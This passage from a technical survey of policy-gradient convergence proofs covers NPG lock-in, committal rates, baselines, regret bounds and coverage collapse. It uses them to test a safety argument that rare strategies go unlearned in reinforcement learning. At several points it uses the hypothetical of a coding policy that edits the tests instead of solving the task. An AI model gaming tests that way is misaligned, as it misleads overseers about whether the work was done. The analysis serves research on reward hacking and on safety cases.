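NPG's upper bound applies to the same problem and guarantees an error below 0.15 within about 133,000 exact updates at $\gamma = 0.99$. A safety argument that rests on slow convergence therefore applies only to a particular update rule, and a developer who switched to one that converges faster would lose the protection, probably without noticing.

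Slow convergence can also delay both desirable and undesirable behavior. If editing the tests earns the highest reward in a coding task, slow convergence postpones that strategy. If editing the tests is second-best and an honest solution earns slightly more, slow convergence can keep the policy editing tests for a very long time.

### Faster escape from near-deterministic policies

Researchers mostly treat these plateaus as a defect, and several papers from 2026 try to remove them. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) keeps the softmax and changes the weight of each term in the update. The weight depends on what Osband calls delight, the product of the action's advantage and its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability). The weight is near 1 for a rare action that does well and near 0 for a rare action that does badly. A temperature controls how sharp this distinction is,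 and at zero the update ignores every action with a negative advantage. Osband reports better results than standard policy gradient methods on image classification, sequence modeling and continuous control, with larger gains on harder tasks.

Mei and Osband explain why this should help near a corner. In the three-action example above, the zero-temperature version drops the worst action's term, and the best action's logit then rises slightly faster than the second-best's instead of falling far behind. In Mei and colleagues' earlier three-action experiment, plain policy gradient had taken more than 7,000 updates to escape a bad start. The new method escaped the same start much faster. When Mei and Osband reduced the gap $\Delta$ between the two best actions from 0.5 to 0.01, policy gradient's escape time grew faster than in proportion to $1/\Delta$, while the new method's grew roughly in proportion.

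Their main theorem bounds the time until the best action catches up with the corner action, or until the policy leaves the region that the theorem covers:

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{corner})}{\pi_0(\text{best})}$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, $\Delta$ is now the gap between the best action and the corner action, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the total initial probability of all actions except the corner action. Mei and Osband describe the bound as logarithmic in the initial probability ratio, which is true for a fixed $\varepsilon_0$. But the theorem applies only when the best action's initial probability is at least $\varepsilon_0/K$, so if the best action is rare, $\varepsilon_0$ must also be small. The bound is then at least $4/(\Delta\,\pi_0(\text{best}))$ times the logarithm. If the best action has an initial probability of one in a million and the gap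 is 0.1, the bound is more than 500 million updates at a step size of 1.

The bound may be very loose, but the opening example suggests that the difficulty is real. It has only two actions, so there is no third, worse action to remove. Near the corner, the zero-temperature update changes the log-odds by almost exactly as much as plain policy gradient does, and training still takes about 5 million updates.

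With three or more actions, the best action can still lose probability if its probability is below roughly the square of a worse action's. Mei and Osband say that the set of such policies has measure zero, but the region below that threshold has a thin but positive area. For example, a policy that gives the best action a probability of one in a million and a worse action 1 percent falls well inside it. Their proof of global convergence also uses a different update from the method they test. It adds each positive advantage directly to the logit without multiplying by the action's probability, which makes it closer to NPG than to the tested method.

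The experiments with neural networks are more encouraging for the zero-temperature method. Mei and Osband trained a network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then tried to correct it with 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Under plain policy gradient, more errors remained the longer the bad training had lasted. Under the zero-temperature method, the error rate hardly depended on the length of the bad training. They also give an example where the zero-temperature method fails because two states share a parameter. An action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, and the policy must choose it with the same probability in both. Plain policy gradient learns to avoid the action. The zero-temperature method discards the negative signal from the second state and settles on choosing the action one time in eleven,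 for an average reward of about −4, when never choosing it would give 0.

Other remedies depend on the starting policy. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) replaces both the softmax and the entropy bonus, so that nearly deterministic policies are provably suboptimal for the new objective. A developer can then restrict training to policies that keep every action's probability above a floor. The floor is proportional to the smallest probability in a reference policy, so it helps little with an action that the reference policy almost never takes. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves that training on data from a different policy can speed up convergence in softmax bandits under certain conditions. Such data can contain actions that the current policy would almost never produce, so a developer who uses it gives up the first premise of the sampled-behavior argument.

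## Proofs for gradients estimated from samples

Exact gradients include the reward of every action, so a fair test of the sampled-behavior argument requires a learner that samples an action from its own policy, sees only that action's reward, and then updates. If policy gradient still reaches the best action under those conditions, a strategy's rarity cannot permanently prevent the learner from adopting it.

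Most of the proofs concern bandits, and whether a method converges to the best action depends heavily on the update rule. Natural policy gradient handles rare actions better than other update rules when gradients are exact, but it can permanently fail to find the best action when gradients are estimated from samples.

### How natural policy gradient locks in a worse arm

In a bandit, exact NPG amounts to raising each arm's logit by the step size times that arm's reward. A learner that samples doesn't know the rewards of the arms it didn't draw. It therefore raises only the logit of the drawn arm $c$, and divides the reward $R$ by the arm's probability to make up for how seldom it draws that arm:

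$$\theta(c) \leftarrow \theta(c) + \eta\,\frac{R}{\pi(c)}$$

This correction, called importance weighting, makes the average update equal to the exact one.

Suppose that two arms each start with a probability of one half. The worse arm pays 1, the better arm pays 2, the step size is 1 and there is no baseline. On average, an update raises the better arm's logit by 2 and the worse arm's by 1, so the policy ought to settle on the better arm quickly. But half of the time the first draw is the worse arm. Its logit then rises by 1/0.5, or 2, which takes its probability to 0.881. A second draw of the same arm adds 1/0.881 and takes it to 0.958. The chance that the policy draws the worse arm at every step, forever, is the product of these probabilities:

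$$0.5 \times 0.881 \times 0.958 \times 0.985 \times 0.994 \times 0.998 \times \dots \approx 0.41$$

The factors approach 1 so fast that the product has almost stopped falling after six draws. Some runs also fail after drawing the better arm first. That draw lowers the worse arm's probability to 0.018, but drawing the worse arm at that probability adds about 56 to its logit. In total, about 42 percent of runs end up permanently on the worse arm.

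Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that whenever all rewards are positive, sampled NPG without a baseline has some chance of settling permanently on any given arm, however bad. This can still happen when each step samples a fixed-size batch of arms instead of one. The proof assumes that each arm always gives the same reward, so unlucky sampling alone can cause the failure.

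### The committal rate

To compare update rules, Mei and colleagues ask what would happen if the policy drew the same arm $a$ at every step. The committal rate measures how quickly the policy would become certain of that arm:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\left\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\right\}$$

For example, if the remaining probability $1-\pi_t(a)$ shrinks like $1/t^2$, the committal rate is 2. For sampled NPG, this probability shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite. For plain softmax policy gradient, the rate is 1.

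That value is the borderline because the chance of drawing only arm $a$ forever is the product of all the $\pi_t(a)$, which stays above zero only if the remaining probabilities $1-\pi_t(a)$ have a finite sum. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, while the sum of $1/t^{1.1}$ is finite. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can converge to the best arm with probability 1 only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm it might draw. A low rate isn't enough, though, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of zero and doesn't converge to the best arm.

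In the two-armed example, let $x$ be the better arm's probability. Under plain policy gradient, each draw of the worse arm widens the difference between the logits by $2x$. As $x$ gets smaller, so do the updates, and after $t$ such draws $x$ is about $1/(2t)$. The chance that the better arm is still unsampled after $T$ steps therefore behaves like

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{2t}\right) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

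Following the updates exactly gives a probability of about $0.53/\sqrt{T}$ that the better arm is never sampled in the first $T$ steps. For a general step size $\eta$ and a worse arm with reward $r$, this probability falls like $T^{-1/(2\eta r)}$, so larger steps can make the wait for the first sample of the better arm much longer.

| Steps | Sampled NPG, step size 1 | Policy gradient, step size 1 | Policy gradient, step size 10 |
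|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.0053 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.41 | 0.00053 | 0.36 |

The table gives the chance that the policy has never drawn the better of two arms that started out equally likely. The last column eventually falls to zero and the NPG column never does, but a million steps are too few to show the difference. The last column would take about $10^{23}$ steps to reach 0.05. Even with a step size of 1, the average wait for the first draw of the better arm is infinite, because the values of $1/\sqrt{T}$ add up to infinity. The policy is certain to draw that arm eventually, but a small share of runs take long enough to make the average infinite.

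Mei and colleagues also prove a tradeoff between speed and certainty of convergence. Their theorem covers algorithms that have the same committal rate for the best arm and at least one worse arm, and for which drawing the best arm every time raises its probability the most. No such algorithm can both converge to the best arm with probability 1 and have some chance of converging faster than $1/t$. If the baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, however, every draw of a worse arm lowers that arm's probability, and NPG converges both quickly and with probability 1. Choosing such a baseline requires outside information about the best arm's approximate reward, which is most of what the learner is trying to find out.

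The result may matter in practice because two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, derive from NPG. Mei and colleagues argue that it explains why practitioners often need several random seeds to get a good result. However, PPO also limits how far an update can move the policy, and they leave open how such limits affect the result. They prove that independent restarts work. If each run has a 42 percent chance of failing, the chance that ten runs all fail is about 1 in 5,500. A developer who trains several copies and keeps the one with the highest reward would therefore lose most of whatever protection sampled NPG appears to offer.

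### Why plain policy gradient finds the best arm

For plain softmax policy gradient, the 2021 paper proved a fairly weak form of convergence, in which the chance of a noticeable shortfall at step $t$ tends to zero. This doesn't rule out a single run repeatedly falling short. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1 if the step size is a small enough constant.

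Analyses of sampled gradients usually require the step size to shrink over time, because otherwise noise keeps moving the parameters. With a softmax policy, this is unnecessary. As the probability of choosing any one arm approaches 1, the typical sampled update shrinks along with the exact gradient, so the noise fades too. But earlier proofs allowed only a tiny constant step size, about 0.00007 for a four-armed test problem in *Small steps no more*. That paper proved convergence for any constant step size.

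The newer proof tracks how often the policy samples each arm. Its main tool is the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, which implies that, with probability 1, the policy samples an arm infinitely often if and only if the arm's probabilities at each step of an endless run sum to infinity.

First, if the policy samples an arm only finitely often, that arm's logit stays bounded. The arm's own draws change the logit a finite number of times, by a bounded amount each time. Each draw of another arm changes it by at most a constant times the arm's current probability, and those probabilities have a finite sum.

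This implies that the policy samples at least two arms infinitely often. If it eventually sampled only one, the logits of all the other arms would stay bounded, and so would that arm's logit, because the changes to the logits always add up to zero. Every arm's probability would then stay above some positive number, so the sum of its probabilities over all steps would be infinite. By Borel–Cantelli, the policy would sample every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

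Neither of those two arms has to be the best one, so the proof must also show that the policy samples the best arm infinitely often. Suppose it doesn't, and let L be the arm with the lowest average reward among those sampled infinitely often. The policy also samples at least one better arm infinitely often, and its average reward eventually stays above L's. From then on L's logit drifts downward, so it has an upper bound. The best arm's logit has a lower bound, because the policy samples that arm only finitely often. L's probability is therefore never more than some fixed multiple $M$ of the best arm's probability. The best arm's probabilities have a finite sum, and the sum of L's probabilities is at most $M$ times that, so the policy would sample L only finitely often, which contradicts the choice of L.

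Once the best arm is certain to keep being sampled, the other arms are eliminated one at a time, starting with the worst. The average reward eventually exceeds that of the lowest-reward arm remaining, whose logit then falls without bound. The average then rises above the next-worst arm's reward, and the process repeats until only the best arm remains. At each stage, the accumulated noise provably grows more slowly than the accumulated drift.

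The theorem assumes no ties because the elimination argument requires a strict ranking. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the result holds without this assumption. The missing proof matters for tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, where every response that always passes is tied. Mei and colleagues show that with exact gradients, when two arms have the same reward and both beat the average, the more likely arm's probability grows relative to the other's until it dominates. Plain policy gradient therefore tends to eliminate a rare strategy that has the same reward as a common one, whereas exact NPG would keep the ratio of their probabilities fixed.

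*Small steps no more* also tests how step size affects convergence time, using four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and ten runs at each step size. With step sizes of 1 and 10, every run came close to the best arm well within a million steps. With a step size of 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck on a worse arm at the end, and with 1,000, three were. The paper does not explain why, but the two-armed calculation suggests a cause. If a worse arm gives a positive reward, a large step can make the policy nearly certain of that arm after a single draw, and the chance of escape then falls extremely slowly.

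### What a value baseline changes

In the failing NPG example, the worse arm gained probability whenever the policy drew it, because its reward was positive. Subtracting the policy's current average reward, which starts at 1.5, reverses this. A first draw of the worse arm then lowers its logit by 0.5/0.5, or 1, and its probability falls to 0.27. Since a draw of the better arm still raises that arm's logit, every draw shifts probability toward the better arm, and the 42 percent failure rate disappears.

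With three or more arms, a mediocre arm can beat the average and gain probability for a while. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022) proves that this gain slows soon enough for the policy to keep sampling other arms. When the policy nearly always chooses one arm, the average reward nearly equals that arm's reward, so subtracting the average leaves almost nothing. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. When the policy samples a better arm, importance weighting gives that arm a large boost. The average reward can then rise above the mediocre arm's reward, after which each draw of the mediocre arm lowers its probability.

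NPG converges with probability 1 only with the baseline, yet the variance of its update grows without limit as the policy becomes certain, with or without the baseline. The usual explanation for baselines, that they reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, therefore cannot account for the convergence.

The theorem requires the baseline to be the policy's true expected reward, which depends on the reward of every arm. Real training uses an estimate instead. When rewards are noisy, the step size must also be proportional to the drawn arm's probability times the size of its true advantage. This cancels the division by probability in the sampled update, so the update loses the feature that helped NPG with rare arms. The resulting $1/t$ bound again contains the lowest probability that the best arm ever has.

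Convergence can be slow. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best 0.95, with noise of about 3 in either direction. The policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm and took about 8 million steps to move away from it. The paper also extends the theorem to problems with many states, assuming that training sometimes starts in each state and that the learner receives the exact long-run value of each action it samples.

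For plain policy gradient, a baseline isn't necessary and can even slow things down. Mei and colleagues ran a ten-armed bandit in which the best arm started with a probability of 2 or 3 percent. Subtracting the running average of past rewards delayed its rise, because that average was close to the reward of the arm that dominated early on. Each draw of the best arm then looked only slightly better than usual and raised its logit less. (Chung and colleagues found earlier that baselines can change where learning ends up as well as its variance.)

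### How much reward the learner loses on the way

Finite-time results for bandits usually bound regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. If regret grows linearly with the number of steps $n$, the learner loses as much per step at the end as at the beginning, whereas if it grows like $\log n$, the loss per step shrinks toward zero.

An algorithm can converge with probability 1 and still accumulate considerable regret. In the two-armed example with a step size of 1, a fraction $0.53/\sqrt{T}$ of runs have not drawn the better arm after $T$ steps, and each has a regret of $T$. These runs alone contribute $0.53\sqrt{T}$ to the average regret, or 530 after a million steps.

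In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) describes finite-time results by Baudry and colleagues from 2025. For two arms with a reward gap of $\Delta$, they show that logarithmic regret requires a step size of at most about $\Delta$. For $k$ arms, they argue that the step size must shrink at least as fast as $1/k$. When all the worse arms have the same gap, a step size of about $\Delta/k$ gives regret of order $k^2\log(n)/\Delta$.

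*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) reports two findings by Baudry and colleagues. With a step size above $3\log 3/(k-1)$, which is about 0.033 for 100 arms, regret can grow at least as fast as $n^{2/3}$ even when the best arm is better by one half. They also found a small error in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret by Mei and colleagues. Lattimore expects a corrected proof to give a regret bound that is a power of $\log n$.

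His own analysis replaces the individual draws with a continuous random process, which he believes, but does not prove, is a close approximation. If the step size is at most $\Delta^2/(8\log(2n^2))$, where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the two best arms, regret is at most of order

$$\frac{k\,\log k\,\log n}{\eta}$$

The second paper proves a similar bound for the ordinary step-by-step algorithm and allows ties among the best arms. Both bounds are weak over moderate horizons. With 10 arms, a gap of 0.01 and a million steps, the largest permitted step size is about 0.0000004. The formula then gives a regret bound of roughly 700 million, even without its unstated constant, although regret cannot exceed a million when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. A developer would also have to know the gap in advance to choose the step size.

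At least some problems require such small steps. Lattimore constructs a bandit in which the best arm gives a reward of 1, the second-best gives $\Delta$ less, and many others give 0. At first, both good arms have above-average rewards, so both gain probability. Whichever has the higher probability gains faster, because the gradient weights each arm's advantage by its probability, so an early lead grows exponentially.

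The reward gap gives the best arm an advantage proportional to $\Delta$, while noise in the sampled rewards gives one of the two good arms, at random, an advantage of about $\sqrt{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Unless $\sqrt{\eta}$ is small compared with $\Delta$, noise mostly determines which good arm has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms have almost vanished. If it is the second-best arm, the policy then faces a two-armed bandit in which the best arm starts with very little probability. Average regret therefore grows linearly unless the step size is of order $\Delta^2$, which is 0.000004 for a gap of 0.002.

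This doesn't contradict convergence with probability 1. The construction needs a number of arms proportional to $\log(n/\Delta)$, so with a fixed number of arms the linear growth can last for a time exponential in that number, but not forever. Lattimore's simulations of the ordinary algorithm show the same random choice of winner and suggest that three arms are too few to produce the effect.

In *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jia and Ouyang (2026) study the same continuous process. They prove convergence with probability 1 at any constant step size when a single arm is best, even if other arms tie. They also prove logarithmic regret under a looser condition on the step size, which must be below roughly $2\Delta/k$ when the rewards have unit variance.

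The regret bound is consistent with Lattimore's example, where steps of that size can produce linear regret, because it includes a second term that doesn't grow with time but grows exponentially with the number of arms. With 20 arms, gaps between 0.1 and 1, unit variance, a uniform start and a step size of half the permitted maximum, this term is about $3 \times 10^{28}$. Lattimore's example has enough arms for the term to exceed the whole horizon, so the bound allows linear regret there. Regret is eventually logarithmic, but this may take an impractical number of steps.

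### Consequences for the sampled-behavior argument

These results are consistent with the per-update claim, since none of the algorithms reinforces an arm for a reward it hasn't observed. But they refute the limit claim for plain softmax policy gradient in bandits. The theorem in *Small steps no more* applies to the earlier example of A, B and C, with B's reward lowered from 1 to 0.9 to avoid a tie. The policy then converges with probability 1 to always choosing C, which has a reward of 10 and a starting probability of 0.0001.

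Under sampled NPG with a step size of 1 and no baseline, the limit claim very nearly holds for the same problem. Early draws make A or B almost certain within a few steps, and the chance that the policy ever draws C, even in an endless run, is about one in 7,000. But if it does draw C, importance weighting adds 100,000 to C's logit. That single draw makes C permanent, so there is no gradual increase in C for anyone to notice.

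A safety case built on the limit claim would therefore have to specify the update rule and the baseline, and show that nobody will run enough copies for one to succeed by chance. The finite-run claim is better supported. Plain policy gradient can go a million steps without sampling a better arm that began with a probability of one half, so long delays can occur even when the better strategy isn't rare at the start. The delays depend on the step size, though, which developers choose for other reasons and may change between runs.

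## Proofs for policies with shared parameters and a pretrained start

Unlike tabular policies, neural networks share parameters between responses. The simplest such policy is the log-linear policy. Each action $a$ has a fixed list of numbers $x_a$, its features, and the policy learns one list of weights $\theta$ for all actions. An action's score is the inner product $x_a \cdot \theta$ (the sum of the products of matching entries), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tabular policy is the special case in which every action has its own feature.

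### Reinforcing an action that was never sampled

When a log-linear policy draws action $c$ and receives reward $R$, the one-sample update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta R\,(x_c - \bar{x}), \qquad \bar{x} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,x_a$$

The score of any other action $j$ then changes by $\eta R\; x_j \cdot (x_c - \bar{x})$. If $j$'s features have a larger dot product with $c$'s features than with the policy's average features $\bar{x}$, a positive reward for $c$ raises $j$'s score.

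Suppose the earlier policy, which chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3999 and 0.0001, draws A, receives a reward of 1 and is updated with a step size of 1. A has features (1, 0) and B has features (0, 1). The change in C's probability depends on whether C's features resemble A's or B's.

| Features of C | Probability of C after the update |
|---|---|
| A feature of its own (tabular) | 0.000086 |
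| (2, 0), a stronger version of A | 0.00019 |
| (0, 2), a stronger version of B | 0.000039 |

In the second row, C's probability nearly doubles even though the policy never draws C. If the policy drew A about 300 times in a row, C's probability would peak at around 0.22 percent, about 22 times its starting value.

As in the tabular case, C's own reward does not enter this calculation, so the first premise of the sampled-behavior argument still holds. It is less reassuring here than for tables, because rewarding a mild version of a strategy can make an extreme version more likely before training has sampled it. As the extreme version's probability $p$ rises, the chance $(1-p)^N$ of missing it falls. The third row shows the opposite case, in which shared features suppress C faster than a table would.

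Shared parameters can also make the best policy unreachable. Suppose that C's features are (0.5, 0.5), halfway between A's and B's. C's score is always the average of theirs, so its probability can never exceed one third, whatever the weights. If A and B each give a reward of 1 and C gives 10, the highest achievable average reward is 4. No amount of training can make C the policy's usual choice. The cause is C's features, not its initial rarity, and a desirable action with the same features would be limited in the same way.

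### Features that rank the actions correctly

Earlier theorems used approximation error to measure how well the features suit a problem. This error is the distance between the true rewards and the closest rewards that a weighted sum of the features can produce. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows that approximation error is a poor guide to convergence. Its example uses exact gradients and four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. Each action has two features, and the paper rearranges these features among the actions.

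| Features of the actions paying 9, 8, 7, 6 | Approximation error | Policy gradient reaches | NPG reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.2 | 9 | 9 |
| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.3 | 8 | 9 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.6 | 9 | 8 |

The outcomes differ even though the three errors are nearly identical. Each error is also larger than 3, the most that any policy could lose here, so a bound on the shortfall that includes approximation error as an added term guarantees nothing in any of the three cases.

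Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient, with a suitable constant step size, converges to the best action from any starting weights under two conditions. First, the features must be able to rank the actions correctly, meaning that some choice of weights puts the actions' scores in the same order as their rewards. Second, each action's features must have a larger inner product with themselves than with any other action's features, so that reinforcing an action raises its own score more than any other action's.

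The ranking condition works because it keeps the policy's weights from moving in the wrong direction. Let $w$ be weights that rank the actions correctly. The component of each update along $w$ is proportional to the covariance, under the current policy, between the true rewards and the scores that $w$ gives. Two lists in the same order cannot have a negative covariance, so the policy's weights never move backwards along $w$. The proof then shows that such a policy cannot settle on a suboptimal action. In the first arrangement, $w = (-1, -1)$ gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which are in the right order. In the second, no weights work. Ranking the 9 above the 8 requires a negative second weight, which gives the 8 a negative score. Ranking the 7 above the 6 requires a negative first weight, which gives the 7 a positive score and so puts it above the 8.

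The other condition matters even if the features represent the rewards perfectly. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, features of (0, −2), (−10, 4) and (0, 1), and rewards of 4, 2 and −2, which are exact weighted sums of the features. At their starting weights, the middle action has nearly all the probability, and the worst action is eight times as likely as the best. The two rare actions differ from the middle one in the same direction, mainly in the first feature, so an update that pushes the policy away from the worst action also pushes it away from the best one. Since the worst action is more common than the best, it has the larger effect on the update, and the policy never converges to the best action.

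The convergence condition for natural policy gradient (NPG) is simpler. With log-linear policies, NPG fits the rewards by least squares and adds the fitted values to the scores, so it converges to the best action from every start if and only if that action has the highest fitted value. In the third arrangement, the fitted value is −0.6 for the action with reward 9 and 3.6 for the action with reward 8, and NPG converges to the latter at an exponential rate. Where both methods succeed, NPG is much faster, as in the tabular case. In the first arrangement, Mei and colleagues show NPG reaching the best action in a run of 85 updates and plain policy gradient in a run of 8.5 million.

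*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin et al., 2025) also finds, for stochastic bandits, that the key requirement is features that can keep the rewards in order. A later paper by Huang and colleagues counts this work among the results that show failure even in the limit. The convergence theorems had ruled out such failure for tabular softmax policies with exact gradients or in untied bandits. So the limit claim, which is false for tabular policies, can be true once actions share parameters. This offers little reassurance, though, because the ranking condition doesn't depend on how extreme a strategy is or how rarely the policy tries it, and a developer could check the condition only by knowing how the rewards rank the actions.

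### Traps that span several steps

Sharing parameters between states creates a different kind of trap. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example with two states, left and right, and two actions, L and R, which lead to the left and right states. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The discount factor is 0.8, and 60 percent of episodes start on the left. The policy cannot distinguish the states, so it chooses R with the same probability $\theta$ in both.

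Always choosing R is best, with an average discounted cost of 1.2 against 5.4 for always choosing L. But if $\theta$ starts below about 0.32, following the gradient reduces it to zero. Starting from the left, always choosing L has a total cost of 5. Choosing R once and then returning to L has a total cost of 6.8, because it adds the cost of moving in both directions. R lowers the total only if the policy chooses it at least four times in a row. When $\theta$ is 0.01, the chance that four given steps are all R is about 1 in 100 million, while isolated Rs are common and nearly always raise the total. The gradient weights each sequence by its probability, so the shorter runs of R that raise the total determine its direction.

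A policy with a separate probability for each state would escape. It would first learn to stay on the right, which has an immediate benefit, and moving right from the left would then cost 2 instead of 5. DeWeese and Qu keep the shared parameter but change the sampling, drawing one deterministic rule and following it for $k$ steps before drawing again. They prove that gradient methods with this change come within a margin of the best deterministic policy in the class that shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

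This matters for strategies that require sustained effort. A policy may sample the first steps of such a strategy thousands of times and become less likely to take them after each failure. But this protection against learning the strategy depends on partial attempts earning less reward than not trying, and a reward for intermediate progress would remove it.

A penalty on the policy can also remove traps if the features are good enough. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* covers log-linear policies with continuous states and actions. One assumption is that, for every policy, a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each action's regularized value, up to an amount that depends only on the state. Another is that no nontrivial weighting of the features makes a sizable share of the actions tie for the highest score. As the weights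 grow, the policy would then concentrate on a vanishingly small set of actions, and the penalty would grow without limit. Training never makes the penalized objective worse, so the weights stay bounded. Every action therefore keeps some minimum probability density, and the error shrinks exponentially.

The policy converges to the optimum of the penalized objective, but the result requires exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The speed of convergence depends on the starting weights through a constant that could be any positive number. The first assumption is that the policy class contains the penalized optimum, which excludes problems like the two-state one.

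### Response coverage

Language models differ from the policies in most of these theorems in another way: their reinforcement learning starts from a base model, a pretrained network that can already produce many good responses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask how the cost of training depends on the quality of that start. Treating each complete response as one action, they measure a policy by its response coverage:

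$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses with the highest reward for prompt $x$. If a model produces one of them a sixth of the time, it needs six samples on average to get one. The coverage is this expected number of samples averaged over prompts, so smaller is better. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If a model gives an optimal response half the time on 99 percent of prompts and once in a million tries on the rest, its coverage is about 10,000.

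Coverage determines how well best-of-$N$ sampling works. This method draws $N$ responses from the base model, without any training, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of them is optimal is at most $\mathcal{C}/N$. On a single prompt where one response in six is optimal, 26 draws are enough for a 99 percent chance of success.

### Losing a response that the base model often gives

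Huang and colleagues prove that it may not. Their example runs REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, with exact gradients on one prompt and a tabular softmax policy, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can cause the failure. For a small $\varepsilon$, at most 1/64, the best response has reward 1, a runner-up has reward $1 - 3\varepsilon$, and about $1/\varepsilon$ other responses have reward 0. The base model chooses the best response with probability 1/6, the runner-up with probability 1/3, and one of the zero-reward responses with probability 1/2.

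At first, the best response and the runner-up beat the average by nearly the same amount, but the runner-up's logit rises twice as fast because the runner-up is twice as likely. Each worthless response is so unlikely that its logit barely moves.

The consequences are easiest to see if we ignore the small difference in reward and treat the worthless logits as fixed. Let $p$, $q$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the best response, the runner-up and all the worthless responses together. The ratios $b/p$ and $b/q$ then both fall at the rate $b^2$, so their difference never changes:

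$$\frac{b}{p} - \frac{b}{q} = 3 - 1.5 = 1.5$$

As the runner-up's probability $q$ approaches 1, $b/q$ goes to zero and $b/p$ approaches 1.5. The best response ends up two thirds as likely as all the worthless responses combined, so training drives its probability to zero along with theirs.

| Runner-up | Best response | Worthless responses | Average reward | Samples needed to see the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
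| 33% | 17% | 50% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 57% | 14% | 29% | 0.71 | 7 |
| 92% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 0.95 | 34 |
| 99.2% | 0.33% | 0.50% | 0.995 | 300 |
| 99.99% | 0.0033% | 0.005% | 0.99995 | 30,000 |

The reward improves steadily throughout. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Without a penalty, the best response starts to gain on the runner-up only when the total probability of the worthless responses has fallen to about $6\varepsilon$ times that of the best response. By then the best response may be extremely rare, and it recovers slowly for the same reason as in the tabular lower bounds.

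Their theorem concerns the number of updates $T$ after which the policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. With a step size $\alpha$ of at most 1/5,

$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

and at some point before $T$ the best response takes more than $\tfrac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ samples on average to appear.

This bound holds with or without KL regularization, a penalty on divergence from the base model that developers often use to preserve its abilities. The penalty doesn't help here because it has to be weak. The base model gives the runner-up twice the probability of the best response, so a strong penalty would keep the final policy from favoring the best response enough. To keep the shortfall to $\varepsilon$, the penalty's weight can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$. A penalty that weak has a noticeable effect only after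 the policy has moved very far from the base model, and by then the probability of the best response is almost zero.

The effect depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on coverage is weaker than the base model's value of 6, so it is uninformative. At 0.001, it implies that at some point the best response takes at least 388 samples to appear, and that $T$ is at least 680 updates. At 0.0001, these minimums rise to 10 billion samples and 57 billion updates. Without the penalty, a separate bound gives at least $4 \times 10^{25}$ updates at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

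Such delays reduce the reward very little, though. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the runner-up's reward is 0.9997, and a developer who stopped training there would be satisfied with the performance. The delay matters mainly when the two responses differ in some way that the reward doesn't measure, as when one is an honest solution and the other edits the tests.

The slowdown is much milder when the gap is larger. In Huang and colleagues' own demonstration, the two good responses have rewards of 1 and 0.8 and starting probabilities of 1/16 and 1/3, and there are 100 worthless responses. REINFORCE with the penalty took 7,364 exact updates to reach an average reward of 0.99.

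### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy is to keep the penalty strong but use the policy from the end of the previous round of training as the reference, instead of the base model. Each round is then an approximate step of policy mirror descent, with a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$. The penalty limits how far one round can move the policy, but over many rounds the policy can move far from the base model. In the same demonstration, resetting the reference every 100 updates brought the reward to 0.99 after 2,911 updates, and resetting it every 10 took 520.

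If each round finds its exact optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, as tabular NPG does. After $t$ rounds,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\eta\, r(x,y)}, \qquad \text{shortfall} \le \frac{\log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}}{\eta\, t}$$

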